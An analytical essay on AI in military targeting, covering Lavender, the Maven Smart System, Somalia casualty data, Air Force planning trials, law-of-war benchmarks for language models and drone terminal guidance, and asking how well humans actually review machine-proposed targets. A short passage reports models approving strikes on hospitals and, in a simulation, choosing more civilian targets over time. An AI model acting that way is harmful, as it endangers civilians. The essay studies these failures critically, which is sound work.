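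The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied in a reply to The New York Times that its command had given sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in every strike. It said that commanders must judge each strike separately, and that its rules may require higher-level approval when the expected harm passes certain thresholds. The Cipher Brief published a defence by writers whom the IDF had briefed during a visit to Israel. They discuss the decision to widen the thresholds and let lower levels of command approve attacks, and reject the inference that Israel was disregarding the laws of war. Much of this later dispute is about rules that people wrote, and less of it is about Lavender.

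### The army's account of its reviews

The army told +972 that its AI systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by Elliott, the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets a machine proposed. He didn't say how many, so it is hard to tell whether rejections are a regular part of the review or rare exceptions.

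Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the army is describing how the tools and the approval process are supposed to work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks. The air force reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott assumes from this that perhaps 10 were reviewing targets at any time. He finds it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace.

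His figures work out to about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. That is short for a disputed building, but may be enough for a rocket site that the army had examined before the war. Seventeen minutes is also 50 times as long as the check B. described, so the two estimates can't be about the same step.

A former military lawyer named Cox, commenting beneath Elliott's essay, disputed its argument that lawyers need not review every file. Cox had taken part in thousands of such reviews, including some late in the American war in Afghanistan, and said that on several occasions his concerns had prevented a mistake that would certainly have harmed civilians. If "several" means five and "thousands" means 2,000, that is one catch in 400 files. This is only one lawyer's recollection, but public sources describe hardly any other catches with even a vague figure for how many files were reviewed.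 At the same rate, reviews of 3,600 targets would prevent nine serious mistakes.

The two also disagreed about whether to separate the people who find targets from those who plan strikes. Elliott wants a firewall between them, so that the people carrying out attacks don't also choose whom to attack. Cox replied that the two groups have to work closely together, and that a firewall would increase the risk to civilians. Uruzgan and Minab give Cox's view some support, since in both cases information didn't get from one group to another. But people who work side by side on the same deadline may also come to accept the same mistaken label.

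*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests these tools are meant more for speed than for accuracy. The decision to stop looking at the raw intelligence supports that view, at least for junior targets in the first weeks.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The American system, called Maven Smart System, brings together data that analysts once had to collect from separate terminals. The platform, built by the company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with image-recognition software (computer vision). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that draws on many sources (179 for US Central Command in 2024) and puts a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm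 or correct the label. A user then picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and sends the order from the same screen.

Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Commanders can also have the system list radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance, according to the Arms Control Association.

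A person can therefore stop a mistake when confirming the label, choosing the target or approving the strike. But the people at each step look at the same screen, so one wrong label can mislead them all, as the database entry for Minab did.

There is some evidence that users notice when the software goes wrong. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers told her team that they had seen an algorithm's performance decline as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers had the developers close by and time to compare the boxes with the picture, and officers in a war may have neither.

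### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision reached an American base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The table gives the investigation's figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the totals.

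| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes on average. Chance could easily explain the gap in the last row, which implies only about 9 strikes before and a little over 30 after.

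The more serious difficulty is that the rules changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This lifted the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, the same standard that Raman and colleagues studied in Pakistan. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

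The strict rule thus applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for none of the months afterwards in the designated areas. Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. The surge also began too early for Maven to have started it. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that first year.

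A fairer test would compare April to November 2017, when the rules were loose and Maven had not arrived, with the same months of 2018. Researchers would also need to know which strikes had used the software, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* raises the possibility that the Pentagon doesn't keep a record, in which case the military could not run the comparison either.

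Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and is cautious about the cause. He concludes more firmly, including in the subheading of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but the same data can't rule out a benefit, because strikes under looser rules might have become even deadlier without the software.

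Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Maven's integration lead told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The new tool was therefore being tested in a place where few outsiders were counting its mistakes.

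Official figures are little help in counting civilian casualties in Somalia. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two from more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, while Airwars' highest estimate was nearly 140 (The Intercept, 2020). The command later opened a new investigation into the 2018 strike after civil society groups supplied information, and published the result in 2025. That same year, it stopped releasing casualty estimates for new strikes. The United States has carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026).

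### Barisha: the vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

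The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine who was inside or why they were on that road. People had to judge that in very little time, with special forces on the ground nearby. Software that detects more objects gives people more to identify, and each detected object is one they could misidentify. Unless they also get more time or a second source of information, the number of misidentifications will tend to rise with the number of detections.

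If the vehicle had carried fighters, the detection might also have saved American lives, which is why commanders want such a tool. The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review that followed an NPR investigation. The public doesn't know what the commander saw on the screen or whether anyone raised doubts.

Barisha was not publicly identified as a case of AI use until Manson's book came out seven years later. The first strikes that the US military itself linked to Maven took place in February 2024. Central Command's technology chief said computer vision had helped find targets in that wave of attacks in the Middle East. Up to three civilians were reportedly killed in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars.

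### Iran: many targets and no review time

The pace in 2026 was far higher. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, including the school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

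The number of people who reviewed these targets isn't public. CSIS estimates that the Maven Smart System has about 80,000 users, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months, and it includes people who don't work on targets. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use of the system rose by 89% during the campaign. That increase could reflect more checking, more target production, or staff officers asking for summaries.

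The time available for each target depends as much on the number of staff, which is missing, as on the pace. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had handled an average day alone, they would have had 42 minutes of working time per target for everything from checking the imagery to choosing the bomb. On the first day they would have had 14 minutes. With 200 people, they would have had seven hours on an average day and almost two and a half on the first. Any review that planners did before the war would add to these times.

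Several other figures for time per target are in circulation, and they cover very different work:

| Figure | What the time covers | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, officer B. | Checking that the target is male | 20 seconds |
| Gaza, Elliott's estimate | One lawyer's review | about 17 minutes |
| An officer with Maven | Deciding on a target | 45 seconds |
| The same officer without Maven | Deciding on a target | 2 minutes |
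| Strikes on Iran in 2026 | Review by a person | no public figure |

The two Maven rows come from a senior targeting officer's estimate, cited in Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds rather than every two minutes. Final decisions were therefore already short before the software, and they can be safe if other people have already done the checking. But when software also takes over much of the earlier work, those 45 seconds may be the only time a person thinks about the target.

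Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that a human will always analyse the situation and apply context and legal intent to reduce errors. Critics such as Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worry that human approval could become "a mere formality". Neither offered measurements to support their view. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven performed in the war.

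### The work of 2,000 people

Advocates often say that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000. The claim goes back to Probasco, who reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of an American cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

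The corps achieved this in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, where no families lived. The published comparison covers efficiency but does not count wrong targets. The two headcounts may also not be comparable, because Probasco includes the staff from whom the Iraq cell "benefitted" but counts only the cell itself for the corps. The corps also relied on at least 21 companies and on the people who maintained its data and satellites.

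Other versions of the claim differ enormously. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said it let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a much larger saving in remarks cited in a Rudaw opinion piece. He said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks for the war in Iran. That would cut the labor by a factor of 650 to 1,300, from between 52 and 104 working hours per target to about five minutes, assuming a 40-hour week.

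Much of the analysts' work in those 52 hours was drudgery. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that people once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Stanley described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Software that removes this work also removes a source of copying errors, and could give analysts more time to think.

But Cukor's rough percentages don't account for a hundredfold cut in staff. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, that equals 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 is a third of that, even if the software does all the gathering. Either the software also took over some of the analysis, or the 20 people analysed less.

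Gathering data can also catch errors. An analyst who phones another office for an image may hear that people there have doubts about the building. Someone who retypes coordinates onto a map may notice a playground. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target raised the matter informally, by telephone. No public source lists the jobs of the 2,000 or the errors they found, so nobody can say how many of these accidental checks the new system has replaced. The army could find out by giving an old-style team and a Maven team the same target list, with errors hidden in it, and counting how many each team catches.

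CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The speed figures are not evidence of whether this is true. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

### How to tell whether reviewers use their judgment

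No armed force appears to publish how often reviewers reject an AI targeting system's recommendations, how long they spend on each one, or how many planted errors they find. A force that wanted to answer its critics could publish these figures.

A single rejection rate has the same weaknesses as a veto rate, but it is more informative when the force breaks it down by the software's confidence. A Lavender reviewer who weighed the evidence should have rejected a larger share of people rated just above the cut-off than of people rated near 100. A reviewer who only listened for a male voice would probably reject about the same share at every rating. Time per target is also more informative when broken down by type of target. If a reviewer spends 45 seconds each on a missile launcher in the desert and a house in a town, the equal times matter more than the average.

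Both measures are probably easy to collect. Users of the Maven Smart System select targets and pass them up for approval on a screen, so the software could record when each person opened a file, which images they looked at and when they clicked. Officers who know that someone is timing them may leave a file open while they do something else, so it would be better to record whether they opened a second source than to set a minimum review time.

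Planting errors is the strongest test of reviewers because the examiner knows the right answers. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose a force hides 50 wrong targets among 1,000 recommendations and reviewers stop 40 of them. Their true catch rate is likely between 67% and 89%. If they stop none, their true rate is almost certainly below 7%. The force should also count how many of the 950 sound targets they reject.

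The errors that examiners plant to test officers have to resemble the real ones. If examiners had added women's names to Lavender's list, the officers might have caught every one and still approved strikes on men who had inherited a militant's phone. A useful test for Maven would include a school with an old military label and a farm truck near a raid. Examiners would also need a reliable way to withdraw the false targets before anyone could fire at them, so exercises like Scarlet Dragon would be a good place to start.

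An enemy would learn little about sources or weapons from an overall catch rate, so secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold it than it may seem. Congress already requires the United States to publish a yearly review of civilian harm. In the latest, the United States accepts that two attacks in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could ask for the results of reviewer tests in the same report.

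## Automated substitutes for the human check

Hiding wrong targets in a list would test software just as well as it would test a human reviewer. No armed force seems to have published results from such a test of software. The public tests cover single skills, such as spotting a tank or choosing the lawful answer to a question. Software does very well on some of these tests, but each skill prevents only certain kinds of error.

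### Recognising objects and people

Automatic target recognition, software that finds targets in images, is older than modern AI. It made small gains in the 1980s and 1990s but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026).

Project Maven's first algorithms in Somalia also had trouble. They assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered on and off, and they marked nearly everything. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them, Katrina Manson said in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). A specialist then joined the analysts to improve the display. They had to choose, for example, between marking objects with an outlined box and with a solid blob, which could hide whatever a person carried on their shoulder. Later an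 algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. This could have saved a soldier's life, but, as at Barisha, people still had to work out who the person was.

In the best-known accuracy figures, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the algorithms also performed poorly in Ukraine when there was snow or when Russian tanks had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were good enough to use there.

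These scores are out of date because image recognition has improved a great deal, but newer ones for military systems are hard to find. An essay in Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) still argued that algorithms can do recognition at a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the US agency that analyses satellite imagery has accredited two AI models under its own standards. The agency apparently hasn't published how accurate they are.

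Software that is worse than a person at identifying targets can still be useful. If the soldiers' and Maven's misses in 2024 had been independent, together they would have identified 94% of the tanks. In practice, whatever hides a tank from the software often hides it from the soldier too.

The bigger problem is that these figures leave out false alarms, which matter far more to civilians than the share of tanks found. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 harmless vehicles, such as tractors, lorries and buses. Software that finds 60% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the harmless vehicles for tanks will mark 6 tanks and 10 harmless vehicles. Ten of its 16 marks will be wrong, even though it is right about 99% of the harmless vehicles.

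### Noticing that a site has changed

Maven's computer vision can detect a build-up of equipment that may indicate a new military base, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Protecting civilians requires noticing the opposite change, when a military site has become civilian.

Researchers have for years tested software on a related task, marking the buildings that appeared or disappeared between two aerial images. On LEVIR-CD, a public collection of 637 pairs of images taken years apart, the better programs score above 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But a program could do this task perfectly and still miss the school in Minab, because the building had been there all along and only the wall, the paint and the playgrounds were new.

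A more useful test would use buildings that stay the same while their use changes, such as a barracks that becomes a clinic. Today's models can describe a playground in a photograph and search the web for a school's name, so this may be one of the easier checks to automate. A model could also easily repeat it every week for every building on a list, which no staff of analysts could do. Somebody would still have to act on the result, and commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

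### Matching a target against the no-strike list

Checking an aim point against the no-strike list is the check that suits a computer best. A program can measure the distance from an aim point to every listed site in well under a second, so it could have found the match that headquarters staff missed in the minute before the Kunduz attack. Maven already outlines no-strike zones in blue alongside possible targets in yellow.

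The main weakness of this check is the list of protected sites. If the list contains 80% of the protected sites in an area and a tired officer notices 90% of the matches, the check stops 72% of the strikes that would hit such a site. Replacing the officer with software that notices every match raises this to 80%, while keeping the officer and extending the list to 95% of the sites raises it to about 86%. In Belgrade, American databases had the Chinese embassy at its old address, so even perfect matching software would have cleared the target.

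Software could also help extend the list by collecting the locations of clinics and schools from maps, government registers and local websites. Some of those entries will be wrong or out of date, and each wrong one may protect a real military target until someone checks it. That delay is reasonable for a building that nobody needs to hit today, but less so for a rocket launcher about to fire.

### Estimating who will be harmed

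Armed forces have long used software to calculate how far a bomb's blast and fragments reach. It is much harder to calculate how many people are inside the building. In its investigation of Lavender, +972 Magazine described an Israeli program that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, the program counted five people in a house where ten had lived.

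The estimate may be right on average but useless for a single strike, because families tend to leave together. Suppose that of 100 such houses, 50 are empty and 50 still hold all ten people. The program's total of 500 is correct. But if commanders allow up to five civilian deaths per strike, all 100 strikes would be allowed, although half of them would hit ten people. Relatives who have fled to these houses from elsewhere would make the estimate worse. Only information about the particular house can fix this, and gathering it takes the time the program was meant to save.

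Faster calculation can also make it easier to get around the check, as the planners of the Hawija strike did by hand. Software could try thousands of combinations of bomb, fuse and angle in a minute. It might find the safest one, or one that only looks safe because the model omits a danger, as the Hawija model omitted the explosives in the factory. To tell the difference, a force would have to compare its estimates with what investigators later found on the ground, which would require many more site visits than the United States made in Iraq and Syria.

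### Proposing plans

The US Air Force has published more about planning than about any other task. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), military staff and software work on the same invented battle problems, such as how to hit a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. After the first trial in 2025, officials said the software had helped to produce three times as many valid solutions and that its errors were "on par with human error" (Breaking Defense). The table gives the later results.

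| Trial | People alone | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with accuracy on par with people |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% of plans valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time, no error rate |

Major General Robert Claude was cautious about DASH 2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of a press release issued a few days earlier. The two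 accounts are compatible, because software can match people's accuracy and still be wrong fairly often.

The number of plans makes those errors harder to find. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be faulty. No staff could read all 6,000, so the ranking determines which plans a person checks.

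*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the most striking comparison, from DASH 3, in which the best of the competing tools scored 97% and the people scored 48%. The Air Force did not say how the other tools did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company with the best tool had prepared the data by hand, adjusting every spreadsheet. The people had about 20 pages to read and an hour for problems outside their normal training, under deliberate stress, and one of them had only two years' training. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

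So the 48% is a poor guide to experienced planners doing familiar work, though it may be a fair one for the first week of an unexpected war, when software that omits nothing would be a real help. But the trials did not fully simulate weather, and people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence about mistakes of the kind Claude described.

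More importantly, "valid" meant that a plan was viable and made tactical sense. The trials tested how to strike targets that someone else had already chosen. The published results don't show whether any plan would have killed civilians, and nobody seems to have included a wrong target in the briefing to see who would object.

The 2026 trials moved closer to that earlier question. In MASH, a larger version of the experiment, one program identified and categorised objects, another matched them with weapons or other means, and a third wrote the plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. If each program is independently right 97% of the time, all three are right 91% of the time, and at 90% each this falls to 73%. A valid plan for hitting a misidentified bus would count as a success for the matching and planning programs.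 A July 2026 trial added changes to the rules of engagement during a timed run. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes that trial but gives no error rates.

### Judging whether a strike is lawful

Language models answer questions about the law of war fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options.

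The questions are easier than a military lawyer's work. One is about an attack on an important target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. The other options are that no civilian death is ever acceptable, or that civilians have no protection at all, so answering correctly doesn't require deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some questions have little to do with targeting, including one about a general's financial disclosures.

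*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the law when recommending what to do. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and gave them to nine models in January and February 2026. Many scenarios contained a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected site.

| Models | Recommendations that complied with the law | Scenarios refused |
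|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85–92% | 8–18% |
| Three large open models | 76–82% | 3–5% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31–39% | 1–2% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | 8–15% | not given |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. The large commercial models mostly got difficult cases of proportionality wrong, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that overlooked legal constraints also broke them more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to detect the problem. Asking models to reason step by step before answering helped considerably.

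Three language models graded the answers with checklists that military lawyers had written. All three were also among the nine being tested, and they came first, second and fourth. The checklists limit how far the graders could favour their own answers, but human grading would have been more convincing. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the best score today is probably higher than 92%. The scenarios were chosen to be hard, so the 8% shortfall does not predict how often such a model would go wrong on an ordinary target list.

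Models may do worse over a long campaign. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) simulated a conflict in which every model tested chose some civilian targets, and the share of civilian targets rose as the simulation went on. The results depended more on the model than on the region where the conflict took place. Unlike a tired lawyer, a model that reviews targets could be restarted for each one if it drifted in the same way.

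None of these tests measures how well a model does the lawyer's job in the targeting chain, which is to read someone else's file and object if something is wrong. Such a test would be easy to set up. Researchers could plant one mistake in each of 20 files out of 200 realistic target files, then compare the objections of a model, a lawyer, and the two together. The results would also show whether the model and the lawyer miss the same mistakes, which matters more than either one's score.

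### Calling off an attack in flight

Some weapons can already abort an attack by themselves in a limited way. An aircraft crew can set a search area for Britain's Brimstone missile, and the missile's radar looks there for objects that resemble an armoured vehicle. If it finds none, the missile destroys itself. This protects people in the area if the tanks have left, but not civilians walking past a tank that is still there.

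A missile could in principle carry software that turns it away from pedestrians, much as some cars brake for them. There seems to be no public trial of such a weapon. The software would have to recognise people from a fast-moving camera within a second or two, and fighters could learn to keep civilians close by so that the missile turns away. Language models are poorly suited to the job because the ones that fit on a weapon are, for now, the least able to judge whether it should continue. The small models in Li and colleagues' test took 17 to 31 seconds to decide, and compressing them to save time and memory cut one model's legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

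### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Armed forces have put far more effort into software that completes an attack after the operator loses contact. In Ukraine, a pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Near the target, the drone flies low, so hills and buildings block the radio signal, and enemy jammers are often close by. Many drones lose their link in the last few hundred metres and crash.

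Terminal guidance is meant to keep a drone on target after it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. The pilot can usually still cancel the attack while the link holds, but nobody can once it drops. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for someone to step out of a house.

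Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are estimates from people in the field, not results of a controlled trial. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI (2025) wrote that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their target, which means 20–40% reach it. From that baseline, the improvement would still be large, but roughly two- to fourfold instead of about fivefold.

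There appears to be no public count of how often guided drones hit the wrong target. The pilot may not find out, because the video ends when the link is lost. The tracking software can also switch from one object to another, for example when a truck passes behind trees and a similar vehicle comes out.

Higher accuracy does not by itself make wrong strikes more common for each target destroyed. Suppose pilots choose a wrong target 5% of the time, and compare the drones needed to destroy 285 right ones:

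| | Drones launched | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, 75% hit, no abort | 400 | 285 | 15 |
| Piloted throughout, 15% hit, no abort | 2,000 | 285 | 15 |
| Piloted throughout, pilots abort 6 of 15 wrong hits | 2,000 | 285 | 9 |

The guided drones do more harm in this example only because pilots can no longer abort. The figure of 6 is invented, and nobody has published how often pilots turn away in the last seconds. Terminal guidance adds very little harm to civilians if pilots hardly ever turn away, but serious harm if they often do what the crew at Shaddadi did. In practice, an army with better drones will also attack more targets, so the number of wrong strikes will rise even if their share stays the same.

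Drones controlled through an optical fibre can avoid jamming while still letting the pilot abort. Both sides in the war fly these drones, which unwind a thin fibre behind them and give the pilot a clear picture until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. But the design shows that engineers can preserve the pilot's final view of the target, though here they did so because it helps the pilot hit.

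### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

Air defence crews have worked with automated classification for decades. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had not been working and that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

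Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but they fired because they were in automatic mode.

Patriot's classifications were fairly reliable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. An error rate of one wrong classification per 20,000 sorties would result in about two errors. When errors are that rare, crews get little practice in doubting the system. The Board also credited Patriot with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, so about 2 in 11 of its engagements were against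 friendly aircraft.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One sailor checked the airline timetable and overlooked the flight. Navy investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", their term for unconsciously distorting data to fit expectations.

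Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the large displays did not show whether a track was climbing or descending. The crew misread correct data rather than overruling a machine that had identified an airliner. The Vincennes is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, but better evidence that a simple automated check might have helped. A program could have compared the climb, transponder code and flight path and warned that the aircraft was probably civilian.

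The Patriot and Vincennes crews each needed a quick way to check the machine's classification against an independent source. The Patriot crew could have used a reliable link to a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were, and the Vincennes crew could have used a timetable search that worked. General advice about how much to trust the machine would not have helped in both cases, because the Tornado's crew would have been safer if operators had trusted it less, and the airliner's passengers would have been safer if operators had trusted it more.

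### Kherson: a person who sees clearly and attacks anyway

Each of those crews believed it was under attack, but drone pilots in and around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, have killed people they could see were civilians. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian forces across the Dnipro river had been doing this systematically since July 2024 and had killed almost 150 civilians. Pilots pursued people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and also hit ambulances. The Commission concluded that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity.

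These pilots had nearly everything that a good check requires. Their small drones had live video, and they could see individual people at close range and turn away until the last moment. But under the four steps to a catch, they had no mistake to notice or report, because the person on the bicycle was the intended target. Requiring a human operator protects people from mistakes, and can protect them from bad orders if the operator refuses, but it doesn't protect them when the operator and the commanders want the same unlawful result.

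Software should not replace these pilots. Commanders who order attacks on cyclists are unlikely to install a program that prevents them, and with a drone that found cyclists by itself, they would no longer need a willing pilot. The human role also left evidence in the videos of attacks that Russian channels published, and the Commission used such footage in its investigation. It is also easier to try a person who watched and chose to attack than to try someone for an attack selected by a program.

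### More checks or fewer doubts

Larry Lewis has made perhaps the most detailed case that AI could protect civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, he and Andrew Ilachinski examined how past operations had killed civilians and looked for software that might have helped. Such software could, for example, detect people entering the area around a target, compare the images used for a harm estimate with newer ones, or recognise protective symbols such as a red cross.

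People rarely make these checks thoroughly. The crew following a car can't also watch every doorway on the street, and nobody reopens a thousand old files each week. Software can give the existing reviewers another source of information without replacing any of them, so it could catch errors they would all miss. It can also be useful even if it is often wrong. If it raises 50 alerts on a list of 1,000 targets and 45 are false, an analyst who spends two hours on each alert will find five wrong targets in 100 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to check the whole list. The danger is that people then stop looking at the other 950 targets.

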